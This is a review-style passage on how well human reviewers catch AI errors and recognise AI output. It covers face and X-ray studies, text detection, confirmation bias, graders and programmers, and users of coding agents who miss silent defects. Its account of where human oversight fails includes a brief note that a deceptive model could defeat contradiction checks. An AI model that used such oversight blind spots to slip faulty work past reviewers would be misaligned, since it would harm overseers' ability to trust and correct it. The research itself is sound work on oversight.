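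It is unclear how long these improvements last. The bird researchers gave their final test the day after training ended, and participants in the feedback and ear-and-mark experiments took theirs immediately. White and colleagues list how long the benefit lasts as a question for future research. Without an answer, employers can't know how often reviewers need retraining.

There is little evidence that training carries over to other categories. In Tanaka and Pierce's experiment, students learned to tell apart individual faces of one race and only sorted faces of another. The N250 signal became stronger only for the first race. They report that in similar studies, the stronger signal didn't carry over from owls to wading birds. Dolzycka and colleagues describe two older studies in which 1.5 to 4 hours of training improved recognition of faces from another ethnic group but not of faces from the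 participants' own group.

Their own experiment tested for a broader benefit. Middle-aged adults practiced at home for about 15 minutes a day for 29 days. One group of 19 memorized computer-generated faces in a program that got harder as they improved. Their accuracy on other tests of face memory did not rise. Another group of 20 practiced answering easy questions about faces quickly. They became faster on new tasks and were still faster on some of them three months later. But they sped up just as much with pictures of objects, so they had probably learned to process complicated images faster in general. In a review queue, that would save time without reducing the share of faults that reviewers miss.

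## Judging AI-made images and text: knowing the subject and knowing the machine

Two kinds of knowledge could help someone review AI output. One is domain expertise, such as a radiologist's knowledge of bones. The other is familiarity with AI output, meaning experience of its typical regularities and errors, such as the overly smooth bones in many AI-made X-rays. People can have one without the other. A copywriter who edits chatbot drafts may know nothing about bones, and a radiologist with 30 years of experience may never have seen a synthetic X-ray.

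Experiments that separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of AI usually mix genuine and AI-made items and ask people which are which. A hit means calling an AI-made item AI-made, and a false alarm means calling a genuine one AI-made. Recognizing that an AI made something is different from finding a fault in it, because an AI-written summary can be entirely correct and a human-written one can be wrong.

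Sometimes the fault an overseer needs to spot is that AI made the image or text. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025. After a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped the trains until inspectors could check the bridge, which delayed 32 services. Anyone who had recognized the picture as AI-made would have had good reason to doubt the damage.

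But a reviewer of an AI system usually knows that an AI made the output. Readers of the Med-Gemini paper knew that an AI had written the radiology report, and this didn't help them spot "basilar ganglia". Experiments that ask people whether an AI made something therefore can't show how many faults reviewers catch. They are useful for testing whether knowing a subject also helps people recognize AI output.

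### Radiologists and synthetic scans

Radiologists have a lot of practice with real scans and usually very little with synthetic ones. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which Mickael Tordjman and his colleagues had 17 radiologists from six countries judge 264 X-rays, half of them AI-made. The first set mixed real X-rays of various parts of the body with images from ChatGPT.

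The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the images without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 7 of the 17 (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. After learning that some of the X-rays were synthetic, the radiologists classified 75% of the images correctly on average, with individual scores ranging from 58% to 92%.

The 41% is a share of radiologists and the 75% is a share of images, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of a warning. Still, ten of the radiologists examined a set of images that included many fakes and didn't report any. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 recent experiments, describes a study of 21 women in which a warning made a clear difference. Women who knew they might be chatting with an AI identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with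 52% for those who didn't know.

The radiologists' experience ranged from 0 to 40 years and had no relationship with their accuracy. Specialists in bones and joints did better than other specialists. On a second set, which contained chest X-rays from a different AI model called RoentGen, individual scores ranged from 62% to 78%.

Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams found much the same in a larger study. According to EMJ's *Radiologists Only Correctly Identified 75% of AI-Generated Images*, they showed 182 radiologists 20 synthetic and 10 real images, including X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans. The radiologists recognized 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones, which implies a d′ of about 1.6. About three-quarters of them mistook one synthetic head CT scan for a real one.

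AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that neither years of experience (p = 0.57) nor familiarity with AI (p = 0.37) significantly affected radiologists' accuracy. But accuracy was higher when the images matched the radiologist's specialty (80.7%) than when they didn't (76.9%, p = 0.012).

Specialists' small advantage makes sense if the fakes are too regular. Tordjman describes fakes with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and overly symmetrical lungs. A radiologist has to know how crooked healthy spines usually are to see that one is too straight, and a bone specialist probably knows this best. More years of looking at real scans didn't increase this advantage, just as more years of service didn't make passport officers more accurate.

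The finding about familiarity with AI is harder to interpret because the radiologists rated their own familiarity. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could reasonably call themselves familiar with AI without having seen a synthetic brain scan. Everyone in both studies was a radiologist, so the results can't show how much better radiologists are than people with no medical training.

### Faces that look more real than photographs

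Almost everyone has a lifetime of practice with human faces, but that practice can mislead them when they judge AI-made ones. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, asked 124 white Americans to judge whether white faces were human or AI-made. Each person saw 50 photographs of real people and 50 faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. They judged 66% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51% of the real ones.

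Their average d′ was −0.49. A negative d′ means people can partly tell two kinds of item apart but tend to mistake each kind for the other.

Miller and colleagues explain this with face space, the mental arrangement of faces by their features. The AI learns from a large collection of photographs and tends to reproduce the most common features. These lie near the center of face space, so the AI's faces cluster around the average. Average faces seem familiar and well proportioned, which people take as signs of a real person. About 69% of the photographs used to train StyleGAN2 showed white people, which may be why its white faces are especially convincing. Miller and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment and found that participants had judged white AI faces to be human more often than real white faces (70% against 52%). They found no such difference for faces of other races.

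In a second experiment, 610 people rated the same faces on qualities such as symmetry, familiarity and memorability, without being told that some were AI-made. Using only these ratings, a computer program could sort the faces into real and AI-made with 94% accuracy. People had evidently seen the differences, but participants in the first experiment didn't know what those differences meant. For example, AI faces looked more familiar than real ones, yet those participants treated familiarity as evidence that a face was real.

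This problem is different from the other-race effect, in which people have trouble telling faces apart. People may also not notice it, since participants who mistook more AI faces for human ones tended to be more confident in their judgments of those faces.

Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 36 super-recognizers (people with exceptional skill at recognizing human faces) and 89 other people. The researchers had removed any AI faces with obvious flaws. The super-recognizers were only slightly better at spotting the AI faces, and some of the other participants outperformed them.

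Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces from StyleGAN3, a newer version of the same AI. Super-recognizers, who are among the best in the population at recognizing people, had an average d′ of 0.02, compared with −0.49 and −0.47 in two groups of people with ordinary ability. The super-recognizers could not tell real faces from synthetic ones, but they were not systematically fooled as the other two groups were.

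### The race of the face and the race of the viewer

The other-race effect suggests that white people might have more trouble spotting AI-made faces of other races. *How do the Socio-Cognitive Impacts of Real vs. AI-Generated Facial Expressions*, a University of Ottawa thesis by Lawrence (2025), gives some evidence about this. Lawrence showed 138 students 288 faces of Asian, Black and white men and women who looked angry, fearful, happy or sad. Half were photographs, and she had made the other half in 2023 with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1.

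Overall, students were better at telling real faces from AI-made ones when the faces were of people of color, especially Asian men, but the pattern depended on the facial expression. Among women's faces, for instance, white faces were the hardest to judge when they looked happy, but race made no significant difference when they looked angry. The students' own race had no detectable effect.

Lawrence thinks the generator makes less convincing faces of people of color because its training images were mostly of white people. She had tried to correct for this by adjusting the generator with photographs of each group, but the difference remained. If she is right, the shortage of these faces in the training images mattered more than the viewers' lack of practice with them.

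This isn't a strong test of the other-race effect, though. The analysis compared white students with everyone else, treating Asian and Black students as one group, and each student's d′ for a given kind of face was based on only six real and six synthetic images. However, Gray and colleagues also noticed that people were generally better at spotting synthetic faces that weren't white, whatever their own ethnicity.

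The students also leaned toward calling white men's faces real and everyone else's AI-made. They were generally worse at telling real from AI-made with women's faces than with men's, and together these tendencies led them to call more of the real photographs of women fake. Someone checking profile pictures for fakes could therefore treat real women unfairly while appearing vigilant.

### Five minutes on flaws

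If people are unfamiliar with AI output, teaching them about it should help. Gray and colleagues tested a training course of about five minutes, which began with six synthetic faces that had visible flaws, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Participants then judged ten faces, with feedback after each, and saw the flawed examples again. Separate groups took the test with and without the training.

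| Group | Synthetic faces caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ability, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary ability, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

With training, people of ordinary ability caught 51% of the synthetic faces instead of 31%, but their d′ was about zero, which means that they also called about half of the real faces fake. Training had only brought them from worse than chance to about chance. It also made both groups more willing to call a face fake, which accounts for part of the rise in the share of synthetic faces they caught.

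In another experiment, participants saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and chose the synthetic one. Because every pair contained exactly one fake, participants couldn't score better just by being readier to call faces fake. Trained super-recognizers were right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Among people with ordinary ability, trained participants were right 48% of the time and untrained participants 42%.

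Super-recognizers didn't gain significantly more from the training than other people did. Gray and colleagues conclude that super-recognizers use some cue other than visible flaws, because people already using those flaws would have had less to learn. If so, skill with faces and knowledge of the AI's flaws each help. Only people with both did clearly better than chance.

### Training on overall impressions

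Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to judge faces by their overall impression instead of looking for flaws (*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*). This approach follows from Miller's experiments, which Dawel also worked on. If people already see that AI faces are more symmetrical and less memorable, they may only need to learn whether these qualities suggest a real face or an AI one.

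The training drew attention to six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. It gave no explicit instructions on how to use them. The researchers tested 45 people before and after the training, on faces it hadn't included. Everyone improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants scored almost perfectly. People's confidence matched their accuracy only after the training. A separate group took the test twice without training, and their results showed that practice did not explain the gains. An online version of the training also worked.

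A near doubling is possible only if people start at around chance or below. BBC News Brasil's *Can you identify an AI-generated face?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from roughly 40% to 80%. Part of that gain could come from correcting a mistaken belief. Someone who is right 40% of the time could reach 60% by reversing every answer, without getting any better at seeing differences. The remaining 20 points would require something else, such as learning which qualities are most informative. MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, a news release from the university that ran the online version, instead reports that accuracy rose by nearly 30 percent in under an hour.

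In February 2026, the Australian National University suggested in its account of the super-recognizer test that people could not easily learn to spot AI faces. Dawel had worked on that study too, but by July her team had published the successful training.

These studies do not establish that teaching overall impressions works better than teaching flaws, because Gray's participants trained for about five minutes and Dawel's probably for much longer, and the faces and tests also differed. To settle the question, an experiment would have to give both kinds of training for the same amount of time.

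Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains a practical argument for relying on overall impressions. A strange ear or a doubled pupil can disappear with the next software update or a differently worded request. The tendency to produce average-looking faces comes from how these systems learn, so it may last longer. But someone could get around it by asking for an unusual, asymmetrical face, or by generating a hundred faces and picking the least average.

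*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* provides the best evidence that training people to detect AI-generated faces can have lasting effects. Its four experiments, with 661 people, combined instructions about informative features with practice on examples. Untrained people performed below chance, while trained people performed above it, even when retested after 20 days.

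All of these training studies used faces from the StyleGAN family. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) notes that Dawel's team still has to find out whether the benefit carries over to faces from other generators. It may not carry over fully, because people's success at spotting AI images depends heavily on the generator. In one study that Ramos reviews, 104 adults recognized 64% of AI-made pictures of landscapes and buildings overall, but only 29% of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev.

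### Training professionals on many kinds of scene

In 2024, Kamali and colleagues tested 32 United States government intelligence analysts on more than just faces, using portraits, full-length pictures and groups of people. The AI-made images came from diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing random noise and are now more widely used than StyleGAN.

Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson and then judged 40 others. The lesson used 50 AI-made images and 7 real ones to show typical mistakes, such as impossible hands, garbled lettering and shadows that fall the wrong way. It also covered cultural errors, such as people or objects that don't belong in the historical setting shown. Half the analysts judged the two sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not be mistaken for improvement.

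Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain was on real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points, which implies a gain of roughly 4 points on AI-made images. If the lesson had only made participants more or less willing to call an image AI-made, accuracy would have risen on one kind of image and fallen on the other, so it probably improved their ability to tell the two apart. But no group took both halves of the test without the lesson, so practice may have contributed.

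Earlier training often made people less accurate with real images, which this lesson avoided. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment in which training helped people recognize nearly 20 percentage points more of the AI-made faces but made them 5 points less accurate with real ones. Whether such training makes a reviewer more accurate overall depends on how many of the pictures are fake. If only 1 in 100 is, the reviewer gains about 0.2 correct answers per hundred pictures on the fakes and loses about 5 on the real ones. The training could still be worthwhile, because missing a fake may do far more harm than questioning a real picture.

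### Subject experts reading AI text

The limits of subject knowledge are clearer with text. Several experiments in Ramos's review tested experts on writing from their own field. Twenty oral and facial surgeons, all experienced reviewers, correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written full-length research manuscripts 54% of the time. Seventeen people who read medical school applications were right about 56% of personal statements. Sixty-three university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

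Of the 24 estimates for text, only two were reliably above 50%. This count may slightly understate people's ability, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of judges, so even an excellent result from a few people could not count as reliably above 50%. For example, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy program got 97% and 99% right.

Still, most of the experts did poorly, probably because they looked for quality. An experienced reviewer can recognize a weak manuscript, but AI-written manuscripts aren't necessarily weak. In several of the studies, judges thought the AI's documents were better than the human ones. When 20 university teachers of English tried to identify machine translations into Arabic, they succeeded only 28% of the time, far below chance. Presumably they expected a machine to translate badly and took good translations for human work.

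*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mistake among teachers who judged essays by learners of English. Experienced teachers did slightly better than new ones with good essays, but couldn't classify the poor ones. They knew student writing well, but may not have known that an AI can write a poor essay when asked to.

Specialist knowledge seems more useful when the text is specialized. In a small study that Ramos includes, five medical professionals judged whether AI or a human had written reports on MRI scans of the lower spine, and they were right about 78% of the time. Some AI-written reports were indistinguishable from human ones, particularly for non-specialists. Five participants are too few to establish how large the specialists' advantage is, but the result is consistent with the small advantage specialists have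 with scans.

### Feedback on who wrote what

Milička and colleagues tested whether feedback could help people learn to tell AI text from human text. They took passages from a collection of Czech texts, including fiction, blogs and speech, and had the AI model GPT-4o continue each one in the same style. Participants saw the AI's continuation beside the real one, each about 100 words long, and chose the one they thought was human. The 254 participants, all native Czech speakers, judged 17 pairs each. A random half learned after each choice whether they were right.

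Those without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and those with feedback 65.1%. When people choose between two items side by side, sensitivity is

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

which gives about 0.19 without feedback and 0.55 with it. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each successive trial in the feedback group and didn't rise in the other. Seventeen pairs are far fewer than the 168 that White and colleagues used to train people to match faces, so longer practice might have achieved more.

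Feedback worked partly by correcting wrong ideas. Without it, participants' odds of being right were almost eight times as high when they found the human text easier to read than when they found the AI text easier. They seem to have assumed that the more readable text was the human one, which was wrong whenever the AI wrote more clearly. With feedback, the odds were only about three times as high, so participants relied less on readability. Some people without feedback were wrong almost every time, probably because they kept using a bad rule and were never corrected.

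The two groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback who felt completely certain were wrong more than half the time, while high confidence went with high accuracy among those who received feedback. The professional face-matching courses, by contrast, made trainees feel more accurate without improving their accuracy.

Participants who used AI daily did no better than less frequent users in either group, which suggests that using AI does not by itself teach people to recognize its writing.

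### People who work with AI text every day

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that familiarity with AI had a very large effect. They asked nine people to judge 60 nonfiction articles, half by journalists and half by GPT-4o. The articles covered general topics that required no specialist knowledge. Five of the nine often used AI for writing tasks such as editing. The other four either didn't use it or used it only for other purposes.

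The frequent users recognized 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. The others recognized 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, for a d′ of about 0.1, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not much below the frequent users' 4.4. Across five such tests, a majority vote of the frequent users misclassified only 1 of 300 articles.

In their explanations, the frequent users pointed to words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", along with formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The less experienced readers suspected AI whenever they saw an unusual word or a neutral tone. They also believed that humans were more likely to write grammatically, whereas the frequent users knew that humans make more grammatical mistakes.

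Nine people are a small sample, and the researchers chose four of the frequent users because the first had done so well. But all four also did well, which would be unlikely if the first had been lucky. A stronger objection is that people who write and edit for a living may be unusually careful readers. The comparison can't rule out this explanation, because the two groups differed in more than their use of AI.

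These readers received no feedback during the study, but they may have had more to learn from than the passport officers, who didn't improve through exposure alone. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows who wrote it, so each draft comes with a correct label, which a passport photograph lacks. Editing the draft also draws attention to patterns in the writing. This may also explain why general AI use didn't help the Czech participants, since asking a chatbot for recipes or computer code provides little practice with its prose. Their passages were also much shorter than Russell's articles.

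For most readers, familiarity with one AI model carried over to others. On articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from another company, four of the five frequent users still caught at least 93%. The fifth relied heavily on typical AI words and had never used Claude, which tends to use different ones. That reader caught 80%, down from 97%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0 to 30%. When the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro, another reader who had caught 87% of the first set caught only 17%. That reader had come to treat informality as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro could write informally. When the researchers instructed o1-pro to make its articles more human, this reader caught none.

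These failures did not show in the majority vote because different people failed with different models. An organization relying on one experienced reader might not notice that a software update had made the reader's knowledge out of date. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may leave fewer or different traces.

### Native speakers who also know the machine

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 people who had both kinds of knowledge. All of them worked on or with AI language models, and they judged texts in their native languages, which numbered nine in total. They were right 87.6% of the time across about 8,800 examples.

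Noticing some of the differences between human and AI texts required knowledge of a culture. In Arabic, Japanese, Hindi, Kazakh and Chinese, human texts contained regional, cultural and religious nuances that the AI's texts lacked. Humans also gave more specific names, places and figures. A foreigner could notice missing figures, but would probably not notice that a text about a religious festival left out something every local would mention.

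Accuracy varied widely between kinds of text. Participants got nearly every Chinese question-and-answer pair right, but one who judged Vietnamese encyclopedia articles scored 50.7%, and one who judged Arabic tweets in four dialects scored 50.1%. In Gulf Arabic, this participant correctly identified 81% of the human tweets but only 29% of the AI tweets, mainly because they labeled most tweets human. The tweets were short, and the encyclopedia articles closely resembled material that AI models train on. Native fluency and knowledge of AI do not help much when a text contains few clues.

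Because every participant knew both the language and AI, the study can't show how much each kind of knowledge contributed. Separating the two would require comparing these participants with native speakers who don't know AI and AI researchers who don't know the language. Most participants also saw a human text and an AI text side by side, which is easier than judging one text alone. A reviewer rarely has a human-written version of the same document for comparison.

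### Knowing the source and judging the content

For reviewing, it matters whether people who can recognize AI writing are also better at judging what it says. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) asked participants to judge whether a human or a machine had written each news item and whether the news was authentic. They could not tell who had written the items. Their average ratings of human and AI texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations.

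People who reported more familiarity with fake news were somewhat better at identifying an item's source (r = 0.35) and judging its authenticity (r = 0.29), so familiarity accounted for about 12% and 8% of the variation. This suggests that some people are good at both, but not that learning one improves the other. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly called everything fake. Reviewers may therefore become more suspicious and less accurate as they tire.

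*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) points out that earlier research hadn't established whether people who are good at detecting AI text are less vulnerable to misinformation. If recognizing AI writing doesn't change how people judge its claims, teaching them to detect it won't protect them unless they also learn to evaluate the content. A reader who knows that AI models overuse "crucial" can identify a medical summary as AI-written within a few lines without knowing whether the dose it recommends is safe.

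## Reviewing answers, code and agents' work: how often faults are caught

A reader deciding whether a recommended dose is safe has to judge the recommendation itself, regardless of who wrote it. Researchers can measure how well people do this by giving them AI answers, code or grades already known to be right or wrong. As before, a hit means rejecting a faulty item and a false alarm means rejecting a sound one. Several of the studies counted only hits, so the criterion in those studies is unknown.

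### Questions outside the reviewer's field

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew little about the subjects they were judging. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three of the four.

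Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of its answers. Everyone faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (38%) answered it correctly in the end. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so the conversations probably did more harm than good on these questions. The overall accuracy implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

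Even 38% overstates how many faults people found. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the wrong answer when the researchers prepared the questions but argued for the right one during the conversation. In 40 cases, about a fifth of all the wrong answers, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive model, or one that is consistently wrong.

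Before the conversation, half of the participants read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer. Considering an alternative can make people less attached to their current belief. These participants' odds on the model's answer roughly tripled during the experiment, while the others' rose fivefold. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but it did not improve significantly more. By one measure, the people who had not seen the arguments were better calibrated, because they were more confident in the model and it was usually right.

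### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

The second experiment gave 106 freelancers much more time to judge 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, or about 16 hours in total. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and the participants 73% to 74% of the time.

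After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among people who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Their confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so the research gave them some evidence of which answers were wrong, but too little for most of them to reject a wrong answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favor and remember information that supports what one already believes. Suppose an AI's answer about a contract rests on five claims, and only the fifth is false. A reviewer who checks the first four will find them true and may feel surer of the answer, even though it also depends on the fifth.

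Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was tiny and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, so these results can't show that reading the AI's answer first does harm. But they suggest that a determined layperson with a search engine could answer many of these questions.

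Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. It could lower sensitivity, raise the criterion, or both. Confirmation bias can affect any belief, whether or not a machine is involved. The two can combine, as when someone trusts an answer because it came from an AI and then looks mainly for evidence that supports it.

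People can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence of disease than two unrelated signs would be. Showing the radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them more information about the patient's circumstances did.

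### Success based on what people already knew

An experiment published by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more encouraging. People who could talk to an AI model did better on difficult questions than people alone or the model alone. Bowman's team thought skillful questioning, such as asking the model for specific facts, had contributed.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data for factual questions and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

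That strategy can beat both the person and the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives about 65 right answers. A model gets 75 right, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 30 and copies the model on the other 70, the expected number of right answers is

30 + (0.75 × 70) = 82.5

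The person gets 7.5 more answers right than the model without examining any of its arguments. As models learn more, people can add fewer right answers in this way.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because they may have had longer conversations about the questions they found hardest. It also doesn't explain why people with AI help beat the model on a separate test about long texts, where they may have contributed skills that the model lacked. But it means a good score from a person and an AI together is not enough to show that the person can catch the AI's mistakes.

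### Lay readers of medical advice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers, five of them inaccurate, about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and fever in children. The share of participants who disagreed that an answer was accurate ranged from 42% to 77% for the inaccurate answers and from 4% to 30% for the accurate ones. Averaging across answers gives a hit rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, for a d′ of about 1.3.

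Bad advice about heartburn was the easiest to spot, and 77% of participants rejected it. Only 42% rejected the bad advice about chest pain, which can be an emergency, and 27% thought it was accurate. Whether the advice sounded confident or tentative made little difference to their judgments, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion.

People who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the chatbot significantly more or less. But the researchers tested their overall trust in the advice, not whether they were better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without having a clinician check them, and everyone saw the answers in the same order.

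People can trust an AI highly even when they are poor at catching its errors. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT study in which patients often trusted an AI's medical recommendations more than a clinician's, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong.

### Teachers who check grades

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts, all graduates who had taught, scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

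They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's sound scores, so

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

The earlier worked example assumed this sensitivity for the newcomer, but the experts had a stricter criterion (c = 0.7). With the same sensitivity and a criterion at the midpoint, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and rejected 29% of the sound scores.

The experts caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They didn't always act on the errors they caught. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error, and in 17% of cases where it was sound. An organization that counted only revisions would therefore have missed much of what the experts noticed.

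The researchers left out any planted error that a person could identify only with knowledge from outside the video. The 44% therefore measures how well people with teaching experience judge teaching, and is little evidence of whether they know enough physics or biology to check the content. For example, a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contained a real error: it placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, when it actually happens earlier. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

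*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), the experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers described earlier, tested whether it matters who made the error. The researchers showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong grade, which was too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others. They told a random half of the teachers that an AI had given the grade, and the other half that a fellow teacher had.

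According to Monash Business School, the teachers were reluctant to correct an AI only when its grades were harsh. They corrected lenient grades at similar rates whichever label they saw. If the AI label had made them look less closely, they should have missed more lenient errors too. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. That would mean the label changed how teachers interpreted errors they had already noticed. In the EduPanel study, experts also caught a smaller share of errors when the AI's score was too low (40%) than when it was too high (51%), but there were only 26 errors and no comparison with a human grader.

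Younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

### Physicians and a mistaken label

Doctors struggled to learn from evidence of a different kind of AI error, despite their medical knowledge. In an experiment by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system labeled fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug that actually worked equally well for all of them. The doctors treated one patient after another and saw each outcome, which gave them enough evidence to discover the mistake.

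In a second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the drug as with it. The doctors did not notice this either, according to DHInsights, and the results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers. The evidence against the AI was in the pattern of recoveries, so medical knowledge may not have helped much.

People learned to match faces in the earlier experiments because a message after each decision showed whether they were right. The physicians saw only whether a patient had recovered, and either outcome is possible whether the AI's label is right or wrong. They had to compare many patients to see the mistake, and the label had already shaped their expectations.

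### Programmers and plausible code

Programmers can check their material in more ways than most reviewers, since they can trace code step by step. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers judged whether each assertion correctly described what the function did.

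They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not they were right. They often accepted plausible lines fairly quickly, spending an average of 97 seconds on the incorrect assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they caught.

The hardest case involved a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is a single 1. The faulty assertion kept repeats from the first list, so it required two 1s and would have raised an error for a correct result. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

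Ten other programmers talked through their reasoning as they judged five assertions each. They often compared the parts of the assertion with the requirements in the function's description. This works well when the assertion omits a requirement, as when one participant noticed that an assertion never checked whether the inputs were whole numbers. It can miss an error when the assertion covers every requirement but gets one slightly wrong. Participants were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition, and in 4 of the other 38.

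Many of the assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgments. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with a complete comment and more confident than with no comment. A coding agent's summary of its own work could plausibly have the same effect.

### Supervising a coding agent

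Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who delegated a whole programming task. Thirty-six participants, most with intermediate skill in Python, each used a coding agent to write six functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they submitted the code, it had to pass an automatic check, which they knew covered only basic functions.

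The agent's code was correct for two of the six functions. For another two it had a defect that made the check fail, and for the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the check did not detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

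The researchers traced what happened in each of the 71 cases.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
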